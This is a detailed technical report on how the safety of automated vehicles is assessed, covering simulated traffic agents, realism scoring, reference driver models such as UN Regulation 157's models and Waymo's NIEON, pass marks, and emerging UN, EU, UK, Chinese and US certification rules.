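The model also never changes lane. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews additions that allow lane changes, as well as "cognitive" models that simulate distraction and slow understanding. The cognitive models are especially useful here because they can produce the late responses that simple rules leave out.

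Learned agents are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, much like the predictors described earlier, except that each simulated movement becomes an input to the next. Their behaviour is more varied than that of rule-based agents, but small errors accumulate. In the system described in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), 32.5% of simulated road users were off the driveable road after 8 s, compared with about 17% in the recordings (a figure that presumably includes pedestrians on pavements). Some learned agents also decide in half-second steps, and Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) say in *RLFTSim* that this may make them less responsive in fast-changing traffic.

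Developers can set the driving style of some learned agents, but should check that the agents actually drive that way. When Lu and colleagues tried to make an early version of their agents drive more slowly, 76% of them stalled. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that its "aggressive" and "cautious" agents usually, but not always, drove as intended.

People in a driving simulator use human judgement and sometimes misjudge. But they know that nobody can get hurt, and they may be watching for something to go wrong. Testing with them is also slow. Twenty people who each face one merge a minute for an hour produce 1,200 merges, so the test could miss a response that occurs less than once in 400 merges.

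These methods have different faults, so it makes sense to test a planner with more than one of them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests five planners in several kinds of traffic, including rule-based cars and cars trained by self-play. A planner that does well with only one kind may be relying on a quirk of that simulation.

### Scoring the realism of simulated traffic

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition that provides the best-known measure of realism. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each entry receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Real traffic could have continued in many ways, but the recording contains only one, so the score measures how probable the recorded future is, as estimated from the 32 simulated ones.

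The comparison uses ten features. Four describe motion (speed, turning rate and how quickly each changes), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision), and three describe the road (leaving it, distance from its edge and running red lights). If a car's recorded speed at one moment falls in a band that contains 16 of the 32 simulated speeds, the probability for that moment is 50%. If the probability for the next moment is 25%, the two combine as √(0.50 × 0.25), or about 35%. The scoring program does this for all road users and moments, then takes a weighted average of the ten features' scores. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions have extra weight.

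Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. In the results that Lu and colleagues list, traffic that keeps a constant velocity scores 0.3985, the best learned model, SMART-R1, scores 0.7855, and the recorded future scores 0.8330. The best learned model therefore closes about 89% of the gap between constant-velocity traffic and the recording. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model, although their comparison gives every model full marks for obeying traffic lights. On the 2024 version of the measure, the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored 0.653, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

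A high score is weak evidence that a model performs well in rare conflicts, because ordinary driving dominates the average. If one scenario in 1,000 contained a serious conflict, a model that scored zero on those scenarios and 0.78 on the rest would lose only 0.0008 from its average score. For comparison, the two best models tested by Ahmadi and colleagues differ by 0.0006.

A less safe model can even score higher. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, while agents trained mainly by self-play scored 0.725 but had a lower collision rate. Fewer collisions don't always make a simulation better, since real drivers crash too. But a developer can't tell from the score whether simulated drivers crash for the same reasons as real ones.

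Waymo's challenge also judges the automated vehicle by how closely it imitates its own recorded driving. The results therefore don't show how simulated drivers would respond to a vehicle with a different driving policy, which developers need to know before releasing new software. Waymo does require entries to model the vehicle separately from other road users, so that developers could in principle substitute new software and test this.

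### Checking a simulation against the track and the road

A track test can show whether a simulation gets the physics and the vehicle's own behaviour right. The developer runs the same concrete scenario on the track and in simulation, and compares when the vehicle detected the other car, when it braked and how close the two came. The size of the disagreement determines which simulated results to trust. If the simulation sometimes overstates the smallest gap by 1 m, a simulated pass with 0.5 m to spare should not count as a pass. The comparison should include hard braking and wet roads if the simulation will cover them, since agreement in gentle tests is weak evidence that the simulation models tyres accurately near their limit.

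The timing of each movement matters as well as its path. Karunakaran and colleagues replayed real lane changes in simulation and measured the position error every second. In their examples, a nine-parameter version of the lane change followed much the same line along the road as the real car but reached each point at a noticeably different time. A 19-parameter version matched the timing much better. At 25 m/s, a half-second error puts a car 12.5 m from where it should be, which can turn a near miss into an easy pass.

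Track tests can't validate simulated road users, because the other car on the track follows a script, so the evidence has to come from real roads. A developer can measure how soon and how hard real drivers brake when the automated vehicle merges, and how often they refuse to make room, then compare these figures with those from simulation. The road data must be separate from the data used to build the simulated drivers, and the slowest few per cent of responses deserve more attention than the average. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes another measure, which counts simulated collisions that don't involve the automated vehicle. A high count suggests that the simulated drivers can't handle interactions even with one another.

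### Signs of a weak scenario set

Outcomes that never vary are a warning sign. If a vehicle passes all 10,000 versions of a cut-in, the ranges may not include any difficult cases. Constant failure is equally uninformative. In the braking tests by de Gelder and Op den Camp, one driver model came within a second of a collision in 4,819 of 4,820 simulations. Every simplified version of the test then earned a perfect F1 score on that criterion, including versions that did poorly with the other driver models. A useful set produces both passes and failures, with enough tests near the boundary between them to show where it lies.

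Another sign is that the other road users ignore the vehicle. A tester can check this by making the vehicle do something obvious, such as stopping in its lane, and seeing whether the cars behind react. This check is useful even when the traffic's makers call it reactive. Yadav and Meisen, for example, train their simulated cars to head for goals taken from the cars' own recorded paths, which could lead the cars to follow the recording instead of responding to the vehicle.

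The most serious sign of an incomplete scenario set is a road incident that matches nothing in it. A test of one car at one dark traffic signal, for instance, does not cover the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of cars needed help at once. After each incident, the developer should look for the matching general scenario and check whether the incident's values fall within its ranges. If there is no such scenario, the set is incomplete, and if the values fall outside the ranges, the ranges are too narrow. If the set did contain the incident and the vehicle passed, the simulation is probably wrong, and the developer has to question the other passes that depend on it.

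## Choosing the human driver to compare with

When an automated vehicle collides in a scenario test, the developer has to decide whether it should have avoided the collision. Some collisions are unavoidable. Suppose a car cuts in 3 m ahead of a vehicle closing on it at 10 m/s. Even if the vehicle braked at 8 m/s² from the instant the car appeared, it would need 6.25 m to match the car's speed. Every vehicle would fail a test that allowed no collisions, so the test has to excuse some, but if developers could dismiss any hard case as unavoidable, every vehicle would pass.

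Test sets designed to be difficult can contain many such cases. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that places hazards in a vehicle's path, includes samples with the hazard half a second ahead. Braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of these samples in one dataset and 28% in another. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) describes a program that searches for scenarios ending in a crash. The paper counts a crash as avoidable if the vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side or enough road ahead to stop. By that test, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable when a simulator's built-in autopilot was driving, and 84.1% when a learned controller was. A raw crash count would therefore be a poor way to compare the two.

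European rules for automated lane keeping on motorways require a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that someone must first establish which collisions those are. Limits like those in IEEE 2846 help identify the foreseeable ones. To identify the preventable ones, *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), uses a reference driver modelled on a "competent and careful" human. If the reference driver avoids a collision in simulation, the collision counts as preventable and the automated vehicle must avoid it too. UNECE also expects automated vehicles to avoid some collisions that the reference driver does not.

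### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

The regulation offers two models as guidance. Performance model 1 ("Model 1" below) represents an attentive driver who can make an emergency stop but cannot steer. In a cut-in, this driver ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 s. Deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s and stays there.

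Suppose the automated vehicle is closing on the other car at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, and the other car keeps a constant forward speed.

| Phase | Duration | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 s | 6.4 m |
| Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

A collision therefore counts as unpreventable if the gap is less than about 10 m when the car leaves its wandering zone. Most of that gap closes before the brakes come on. A driver who needed no time to perceive the risk would require only 7.8 m, so a vehicle that collided after a cut-in at 9 m would pass against Model 1 but fail against this quicker driver.

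The 2 s rule makes no difference here, because a 10 m gap is only 1.8 s at this closing speed. At closing speeds above about 93 km/h, however, a driver who waits until 2 s before impact can't slow down in time, so Model 1 crashes even if the slow car pulls out 200 m ahead. An attentive person would have started braking much earlier.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger. It comes from fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no answer with a degree between 0 and 1. The model first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the vehicle, and whether it would arrive in the vehicle's path before the vehicle had passed it. It then calculates two degrees of danger:

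- The proactive measure compares the gap with the distance needed to stop if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 if gentle braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, with a few metres to spare, and 1 if even 6 m/s² would not.
- The critical measure assumes that the other car keeps its speed. It is 0 if braking at 4 m/s² would prevent a collision, and 1 if even 6 m/s² would not.

When the critical measure is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive measure. Otherwise, it brakes at 4 m/s² plus the critical measure times 2 m/s². It takes 0.75 s to respond.

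The table below applies both models to an automated vehicle travelling at 60 km/h when a car cuts in at 40 km/h, the same closing speed as before. It shows how hard each model would brake at a given gap, after detecting the cut-in and before the vehicle has slowed down.

| Gap | Model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 0 | 2.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 7.6 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
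| 7.5 m | 7.6 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 5 m | 7.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The Fuzzy Safety Model can manage with weaker brakes because it uses them earlier. But it responds to very small sideways movements. If the cars are each 4.5 m long, 40 m apart along the road and 1.6 m apart sideways, a drift of 0.18 m/s is enough to make it brake, though only at 0.7 m/s². Many drivers would not notice such a drift, or would wait to see whether it continued.

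### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. Their data came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on their usual drives. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from the video, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. The other car always repeated its recorded path. With no response, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a collision.

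Model 1 crashed in three of those 24 cases, although the human drivers had avoided a crash in all of them. It braked in 34 of the 38 cases, later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 s. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes. It braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 cases, by a median of 0.7 s over all cases. In five cases it braked more than 2 s earlier, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

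In all three of Model 1's crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model takes 1.15 s to respond, however urgent the situation. If a car 1.8 m wide drifts at 0.5 m/s from the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it is about 0.1 m over the line when Model 1 starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 m over. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to the model, such as the other car's sideways speed, because people respond sooner when a conflict develops faster.

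The sample is small and not random. It excludes drivers who steered away and those whose distraction contributed to the conflict. About a third of the remaining drivers were under 25. Olleja and colleagues believe that the group probably drove no better than average, in which case a careful driver should have done at least as well. Using near-crashes favours the humans in any comparison, since these are conflicts in which a crash was avoided, but this bias is probably slight because only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original selection were crashes.

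The main case for the Fuzzy Safety Model comes from its creators at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) used drone recordings of German motorways to compare it with Model 1, RSS and a simpler cut-in formula from elsewhere in the regulation. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, none of which had ended in a crash. Model 1 wrongly classified nine as unpreventable and the simpler formula 14, while RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model made no such errors. In the misjudged cases, the real drivers had seen the cut-in coming and slowed early, never braking harder than 3 m/s².

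Mattas and colleagues also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in adjacent lanes throughout. Model 1 braked needlessly three times, RSS 786 times and the Fuzzy Safety Model 15,782 times (about 6% of cases). Most of the Fuzzy Safety Model's braking was gentle. The real drivers had also slowed at some point in 190,063 of the cases, though often for other reasons. RSS braked less often than the Fuzzy Safety Model but much harder, which would surprise drivers behind.

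The versions tested differ slightly from those in the amended regulation. Mattas and colleagues set gentle braking at 3 m/s² instead of 4. At the speeds in the table above, this makes the Fuzzy Safety Model start braking at a gap of about 54 m instead of 42 m, so the regulation's version should brake less often when it doesn't need to. Mattas and colleagues also had Model 1 wait until the other car had moved a further 0.72 m sideways, whereas the amended text has it wait 0.4 s. At a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s, the move takes 0.8 s, and this longer wait may account for some of the nine errors. However, Olleja and colleagues used 0.4 s and still found Model 1 too slow.

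The two studies agree about Model 1 and agree that the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes early, but they disagree about whether early braking is a fault. Mattas and colleagues regard anticipation as part of careful driving, and note that a manufacturer need not copy the model's braking as long as its vehicle avoids the same collisions. Olleja and colleagues reply with the example of a car that drifts slightly, straightens up and then darts across. The model avoids the crash because it has already slowed for the drift, while a careful person who ignored the drift might not, so the scenario would count as preventable even if no human could have prevented it.

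That is a fair objection to calling the model human, but as a pass mark it errs on the side of safety. Under Model 1, a vehicle can pass despite crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. An over-strict mark is a problem if manufacturers meet it by making their vehicles brake for every small movement in the next lane. The trade bodies CLEPA and OICA also set out concerns about a proposed performance model in a July 2021 paper, which is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

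The regulation allows guidance from either model, so a manufacturer whose vehicle fails against one can point to the other. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) identifies another gap, that the regulation does not tie its comparison with human performance to a specific ODD. A competent driver can avoid different collisions on a dry, empty motorway than in heavy spray.

The Fuzzy Safety Model can also grade how difficult a preventable scenario is. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) tested this with staged cut-ins and found that the model sorted them usefully by difficulty. Grading can stop a manufacturer from choosing only easy scenarios, which is a risk when a track campaign has room for just a few dozen scenarios.

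### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo needed a reference driver for city streets, where vehicles have to avoid pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. Kusano and colleagues (2022) describe the collision avoidance testing that Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The testing covers only urgent conflicts in which the Waymo vehicle has to respond to another road user.

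Engineers first list possible conflicts by combining types of road user, road layouts and manoeuvres. They discard combinations that fall outside the ODD or cannot lead to a collision, and compare the rest with crash records, recordings of human near-crashes and Waymo's own driving. For San Francisco, they started from the scenarios for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and looked for differences. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common in the new areas, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. They added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crossing, or a person jumps down from the back of a double-parked lorry.

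The engineers then choose versions of each conflict that can separate good responses from bad ones. To check this, they vary the reference driver's response time in fixed steps and test statistically whether its collision rate changes. If slower responses don't raise the collision rate, the scenarios in that group are too easy or too hard to be informative, and the engineers collect more scenarios.

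The reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It is sober and is always looking at the danger when the conflict begins. Kusano and colleagues say that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road at times. Its response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until it is unmistakable. With an illustrative intercept of 0.5 s and slope of 0.5, the driver would respond in 0.7 s to an event that unfolds over 0.4 s, and in 1.5 s to one that unfolds over 2 s. Model 1 would take 1.15 s in both cases. Olleja and colleagues found that the UN models lack this dependence on urgency, and they recommend considering NIEON's approach for future benchmarks.

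Once NIEON begins to respond, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the standard stricter. In reconstructions of fatal crashes with NIEON as the responder, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk it was exposed to. Waymo can also make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, and uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The 2022 account doesn't give either value, so outsiders cannot reproduce the standard.

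Waymo then runs the software and NIEON through the same simulated scenarios and compares how many collisions and serious injury events each has. A serious injury event is a collision in which the modelled chance of a serious injury reaches 5% for crashes between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. The software must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in each of 35 groups, defined by the type of conflict and the other party. It must also do so across all vehicle conflicts together and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

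Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor ones with cyclists, but it can still hide failures within a group. If NIEON collides in 40 of 400 scenarios and the software in 38, the software passes, even if NIEON easily avoided a collision in some of those 38. Kusano and colleagues accept this because they consider it impractical to beat the reference driver in every variation.

To check the simulation, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft dummies that a car can hit without harm. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. Across about ten runs of the whole evaluation with unchanged software, a group's collision result usually varied by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios. If the software beats NIEON by less than that in a group, it could have passed by chance.

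The final set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo reported that the software met the pass mark on both measures, but did not publish the results for each group. It also reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the software was the responder, all based on moments when a test driver had taken over. The scenario set did not cover 106 (25%) of them. Almost half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but a quarter is a large share to miss in a city where it had already been testing.

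One result shows the limits of counting collisions. In a group of pedestrian crossings, the new software had more collisions than the previous release because it braked early instead of passing close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the software still passed in that group. That may well be right, but it means the decision also depended on experts' judgement of what is cautious.

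### What Waymo's test leaves out

The collision count excludes cases where the vehicle is hit only from behind or while stationary. Kusano and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison, because NIEON would be hit in the same cases. That seems less certain when the software brakes earlier or harder than NIEON. The injury count has no such exclusion, but neither count includes secondary conflicts, in which the vehicle's evasive action causes a collision with someone outside the original conflict. In the motorway cut-in, a vehicle could still pass after braking so sharply that the van behind ran into it.

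Waymo left secondary conflicts out of the test because including them would require estimating how other people respond. The test also excludes sensor failures and conflicts that the vehicle starts, which the company covers elsewhere. It does not weight scenarios by how common they are, so the results cannot be turned into a crash rate.

The published results are now four years old and cover streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph, not the motorways that Waymo's cars used later. Waymo said in 2022 that it was continually tightening its targets. Its researchers have also worked with Delft University of Technology on a successor to this kind of driver model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) aims to describe how people avoid collisions with a single model, whereas NIEON combines one model for the response time with another for the manoeuvre. Waymo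 paid for part of the Delft work, and patent applications may cover some of the techniques, which could complicate their use in regulation. The EU-funded i4Driving project may provide a public alternative. According to CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours*, it has built a library of human driver models to serve as a safety baseline.

### Pass marks without a reference driver

A behaviour-based pass mark works more like a driving test. The tester sets tasks that any competent driver should manage, and the vehicle has to complete them without a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied a "Driver Licensing Test" of 14 scenarios to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed six. In one failure, it did not brake for a person crossing the road until the vehicle was very close, and then it braked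 too weakly.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a later round that included 108 cut-ins. Autoware had no collisions and passed. Its rating for caution depended on the measure used, with 98 of the 108 runs rated "ultra-conservative" by time to collision but only 20 by the size of the gap.

This kind of mark is easy to understand and doesn't require agreement on how fast a careful person reacts. But testers still apply a human standard when they choose the cases, because they have to decide which tasks a competent driver should manage. The sample also limits what a pass can show. If the 108 runs were a random sample of cut-ins, finishing them without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to about 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

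A statistical pass mark sets a maximum rate, such as one dangerous action in a given number of hours. Mattas and colleagues consider this the most natural form for policymakers, who care about how many people are hurt, but they also consider it very hard for a developer to prove before release that a vehicle meets the limit. Crash rates in service are known only after the release decision.

The choice of safety measure can decide which vehicles pass. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures, including RSS, the Fuzzy Safety Model and a measure from Regulation 157, on vehicles following one another in ordinary motorway traffic and in staged near-collisions. The average agreement between measures was 0.65, on a scale from 0 (two measures never agree) to 1 (they always agree). Many of the 33 were never meant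 as pass marks, but a developer who may choose the measure after seeing the results has ample opportunity to pick a favourable one, so a regulator should fix the measure in advance.

A reference driver and a maximum rate also catch different faults. Suppose human drivers meet 100 conflicts over some distance and collide in 10% of them, or 10 collisions. An automated vehicle that collides in only 5% of its conflicts does better than the human in matched scenarios. But if its hesitant driving leads others to cut in, so that it meets 300 conflicts over the same distance, it will have 15 collisions. A comparison with a reference driver cannot detect the extra conflicts, however good the driver model, because it starts only once a conflict has begun.

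## Meeting the certification rules

UN Regulation 157 (2021), on automated lane keeping, sets some numerical limits that an authority can check, such as a minimum following distance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the regulation also has general requirements with no strict measure, for which the manufacturer has to argue that it complies and support the argument with figures. Two newer UN rules, which the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved in June 2026, rely mainly on such arguments.

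The two rules share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. An approval from one participating country counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such global regulations as non-binding templates that each country can choose to write into its own law.

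Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries the formal notice on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, later than UN News had expected, which was about a month after the June vote. No manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation until it takes effect.

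### From fixed tests to a safety case

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the ADS. For the motorway cut-in, these procedures might specify who reviews a near miss and who can order a software change. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of GTR 26 called for regular internal and external audits of the system.

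The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible. It compiles the results into a safety case, which must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The authority reviews the case and may run tests to confirm it. After release, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles, reports safety-relevant events to the authority and uses what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety-related data.

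Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Authorities will therefore have to judge the quality of an argument, which takes more expertise than checking a test-track result.

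### Collisions, other road users and disruption

The draft of GTR 26 required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". For critical situations, it added that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists late changes to Regulation 185 on numbering, fallback and data recording, but none on collisions.

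Much depends on the meaning of "cause". If a car cuts in and the automated vehicle runs into it, the manufacturer could argue that the other driver caused the crash. That argument shouldn't succeed, because Inside Global Tech lists a separate requirement to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects. The engineering body SAE also proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of each collision during testing. If the ADS had played any part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the factors involved. This test is wider than legal blame and would cover a vehicle that brakes so sharply for a cut-in that the van behind hits it.

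The term "other road user" also caused some argument. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition, and some delegates asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, distinguishes people who use the road knowing its rules from children and animals, who may not respond predictably to rules or signals. A safety case would have to cover both groups. That would be useful, because a planner may be designed on the assumption that others will make room, and there is no basis for assuming that of a toddler or a dog. But an adult who knows the rules and steps out to make the vehicle stop would fall into the supposedly predictable group.

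Regulation 185 also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, so a manufacturer can't meet the collision requirement with a vehicle that hardly moves. Britain proposed guidance in April 2026 to make clear that a vehicle may still "allow normal interaction". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) gives examples in which others have to adjust their speed: joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn. The examples don't specify how much adjustment is reasonable. For a merge, an authority will have to set its own limit between making the driver behind brake at 1 m/s², which is plainly normal, and at 6 m/s², which is not. It will also have to decide whether to judge one vehicle or a fleet, a distinction that mattered in the San Francisco power cut.

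### What "competent and careful" means

Both rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but do not specify how to determine what such a driver would do. The proposed guidance describes this driver as a general concept that applies to any technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the July 2026 wording, a manufacturer must explain how it interprets the concept and allow for national differences. It may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or both, and no approach is presumed better.

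This avoids writing one doubtful driver model into law, but two manufacturers can then face different standards. As the earlier example of a cut-in at 9 m showed, the same collision can be excused under Regulation 157's first driver model and count as a failure under a quicker one. An authority can't reject the slower model just because it prefers the quicker one. It can ask why the chosen model suits these roads, and it should ask whether the manufacturer chose it before seeing the results.

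The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. In September, the World Forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) asked for it to go to the November session as an informal paper and to the March 2027 session for possible adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries had wanted to finish it sooner, but others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. Even if adopted, the guidance will add no requirements, because the regulations remain the only authoritative texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

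### Questions left for the second phase

A working group was due to start on amendments in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

One item on its list is end-to-end learned systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision. According to a Japanese paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the root cause of a crash. If SAE's proposal on test collisions became part of the guidance, a manufacturer with such a system might be unable to provide the analysis it calls for. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether these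 systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text.

The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through company procedures for data, training, testing and updates, which would avoid running special tests for AI and re-approving each updated model. But good procedures don't show that a new version is safe, because other drivers may respond to it differently. Updates that affect interaction therefore still need new tests.

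*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable outlines for the safety cases of vision-language-action systems, which combine camera images with instructions in ordinary language. It applies the outlines to one such system, SimLingo. The outlines mainly address hazards from users' instructions, so an assessor would still need separate evidence about how the system responds to other drivers.

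British officials also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. They suggested considering rules for what an ADS must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

### The EU, Britain, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for automated valet parking. A manufacturer must deal with nominal scenarios (ordinary interactions), critical scenarios (such as very unlikely events) and failure scenarios. The regulation remains in force in a version dated 24 March 2026, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows an amendment that adds an annex of technical requirements for valet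 parking. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring in Regulation 185 soon after that regulation was adopted.

The EU defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This differs from the UN's comparison because ordinary manual driving includes tired and careless drivers. The word "overall" also seems to allow a system to handle cut-ins worse than people do if it makes up for this elsewhere, so an assessor should ask for separate results on cut-ins. The drafters knew about the problem of cut-ins, since a clause reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) required the system to keep enough space behind the vehicle in front and to readjust after another road user had temporarily taken that space away.

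Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In the report behind the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low. The commissions also discussed the need for a measurable standard. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules, adopted on 24 June, to help automated vehicles reach British roads.

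China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers self-driving systems that may hand control back to a person and those that need no such person. China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. For instance, if the person doesn't take over when asked, the system must be able to change lane on its way to a safe stop. This adds a new interaction to validate, because a car already in difficulty has to find a gap among other drivers.

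In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and GTR 26 doesn't bind them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to begin a process for incorporating a new global regulation, but may notify the World Forum in writing that it cannot do so. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not adopt GTR 26. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. For now, states can restrict automated vehicles themselves, as California did by banning Waymo from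 motorways.

### Assessing the claim "the vehicle responds safely to cut-ins"

If a manufacturer seeks approval for a motorway system and its safety case claims that the vehicle responds safely to cut-ins, the assessor should first ask for a version of that claim specific enough for a test to disprove. It might read: "On the listed motorways, in dry or wet weather and at up to 110 km/h, the vehicle avoids every cut-in collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid, and does not make an attentive following driver brake harder than 5 m/s²."

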